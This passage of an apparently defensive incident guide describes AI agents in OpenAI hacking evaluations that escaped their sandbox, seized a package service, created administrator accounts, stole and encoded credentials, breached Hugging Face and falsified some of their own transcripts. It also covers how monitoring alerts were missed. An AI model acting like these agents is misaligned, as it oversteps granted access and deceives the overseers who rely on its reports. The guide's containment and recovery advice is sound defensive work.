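| Agents enrol outside devices in the private network | Single-use keys that work only from expected addresses | Blocks most enrolments |
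| Agents forge identity tokens | A signing service that checks each request | Prevents theft of the key |
| Agents submit a change to private code | Limits on what the build system will run | This control existed, and it held |

Few of these controls are new or specific to AI. trackr.live maps the incident to SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, under headings such as least privilege and key management. This unofficial mapping may help a team whose organisation already has to follow the catalogue, but the headings are too broad to show whether a dataset worker needs a virtual machine.

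A small team that can implement only a few of these measures should start by limiting the loader's credentials and network access. Both changes take little effort, and together they would have hindered most of the stages that followed the first file disclosure.

### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face closed the processing paths that the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept. Callahan (2026), in *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem*, adds that the company blocked workers' access to cloud metadata, rebuilt the affected cluster from scratch and gave the connector separate credentials for each cluster. Delinea reports that the connector was shut down and was being rebuilt, so the new credentials may belong to its replacement.

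Hugging Face's most laborious repair was probably replacing every credential its infrastructure used, even on clusters that the agents had never entered. This was sensible because the credentials were long-lived and shared, so the company couldn't easily establish where a stolen one had worked. That difficulty is also a good reason to do the work of setting up narrow credentials before an intrusion.

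OpenAI made its most drastic changes on 20 July. It required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine, at first denied them all outbound network access, and then removed the package service from that environment. High-risk workloads now have two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one in the wider cluster, so a mistake in one shouldn't be enough to let an agent out. OpenAI is also trying to prevent workloads from changing their own network rules.

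These repairs fit the failures well, but OpenAI's report describes some as still in progress in August. A company under pressure to run experiments will also keep receiving requests for exceptions, which will need as much attention as the sandbox. According to the report, OpenAI already allows some research workloads to fetch live internet content case by case.

### Alarms that nobody acted on

Both companies' systems detected something before anyone understood it.

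Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts, and the models linked separate signals to one attack. But the system did not rate the attack as serious enough to alert the on-call team, and Hugging Face says it lost "precious time" as a result. noze attributes the failure to a lack of correlation between the signals, but Hugging Face's own statement, which Delinea quotes, attributes it to the severity rating. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

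OpenAI had more warnings and took longer to connect them.

| Date | What OpenAI's monitoring or staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A network scan from an ExploitGym run that was using the package service to reach other systems | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | The package service had failed, and someone had taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt it and resumed the tests two days later |
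| 19 July, 12:03 | Unusual use of identities connected with the package service | Began to stop the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files | Told Hugging Face and linked the two incidents |

Twenty-three days passed between the first of these alerts and the discovery of the link with Hugging Face. A hacking test is supposed to produce signs of hacking, so an alert from one is easy to dismiss. Hugging Face had no such innocent explanation for an intruder in its production systems. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the importance of the agents' message board in early July.

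Under OpenAI's new rule, its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Some computing time is lost whenever a harmless run is paused. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, a response within an hour would have been fast enough in July.

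Loaders are easier to monitor than most programs because they do little. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends alerts for a data-processing program that starts a command line or a download tool, searches for credentials, or contacts an unfamiliar address. It also recommends watching for stolen credentials being used elsewhere. Reputation lists help less because the agents sent their traffic through well-known public services. Elastic also lists signs that suggest an agent rather than a person, such as repeating an action that already succeeded or naming a benchmark.

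A lack of further alerts is poor evidence that an intrusion has ended. According to trackr.live, Amazon's threat detection can learn to treat continuing activity from an outside address as normal and stop reporting it. Responders should keep the first alert open until someone has explained it.

### Evidence that commercial models refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with the help of commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. noze names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, so the attackers' data and the stolen credentials never left its systems. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days.

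The analysis showed the company that a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the exposed credentials, because the agents had encoded the rest. A team that replaced only the credentials found by that search would have left most of the others working.

Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center adds that the test should use real malicious material, since a model that answers general security questions may still refuse to analyze the evidence. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary workstation, and even Hugging Face used a compressed version. A small team could arrange access to a rented private machine, or keep the contact details of an outside investigator who has a suitable one. A person should check any model's main findings against the original logs.

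### Responding to a compromised loader

The following procedure assumes that a loader has run an outsider's code or disclosed private files.

1. **Contain.** Cut the machine's network connection, stop every job that uses the same loader or file, and block the file from loading again. Save the disk, the logs and, if possible, the memory before deleting anything. Don't restart because one flaw has a fix. OpenAI's tests had been running again for no more than about a day when agents got out through the rebuilt package service.
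2. **List what the process could reach.** Use the inventory of accounts, credentials, addresses and shared folders from the start of the project. Include everything the process had permission to read, whether or not the logs show that it did.
3. **Rotate credentials.** Start with signing keys and any credential that can create others. Replacing a key doesn't immediately cancel the old one, as trackr.live explains, because services may keep a stored copy and accept it for hours. Make each service drop the old key, and look for accounts that the intruder added. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts. Search shared storage for stolen keys too, since agents on 19 July reused material that earlier agents had left in a cache.
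4. **Set the dates.** The period of suspicion starts when the harmful file first loaded, which may be weeks before the alarm. It ends when the last stolen credential stopped working.
5. **Find the affected outputs.** List every model, dataset and score that the process or its credentials could have changed in that period, then everything that later jobs made from them.
6. **Check, rebuild or rerun.** Use the table below, and work on clean machines with fresh installations.
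7. **Tell the people affected.** They include the hub, the owners of any exposed tokens, and anyone who downloaded a suspect file.
8. **Restart deliberately.** One named person should confirm that the team has closed the way in, replaced the credentials and tested the isolation.

| Output | Evidence that it is unchanged | What to do without that evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | A matching hash from before the intrusion, stored where the process couldn't write | Recreate it from the original files |
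| Trained weights | A matching hash, and clean training data | Return to a snapshot from before the intrusion, or train again |
| Converted model | The same arrays after a new conversion on a clean machine | Replace it |
| Cached file or container image | A hash that matches the one its creator published elsewhere | Delete it and download it again |
| Test score | Complete records from a separate scorer, and no sign that the answers leaked | Withdraw it and rerun the test, with new secrets or questions if the answers leaked |

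An agent's own transcript shouldn't count as evidence for a score, because agents falsified some of theirs in July.

A search of code repositories after an intrusion needs to include deleted work, because a review of only the current branches could miss some changes. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, but OpenAI's later account describes a branch that the agents had changed and somebody then deleted. The published packages and images matched their expected hashes, so the change probably didn't affect users.

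Models can also be hard to find. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the affected family of models, then found another copy in use six days later. A record of which snapshots exist, where they are and what each one was trained from makes finding them much quicker.

Isolating the evaluation job from the first section would leave less to investigate after an intrusion. Suppose a harmful benchmark file ran code in that job on Tuesday and the team found out on Friday. The job shared a download folder with 12 other jobs that ran in between, and its token could write to three repositories, so the team has to investigate 13 scores and three repositories. If the folder had been read-only and the process had no token, the team would only have to rerun one job.
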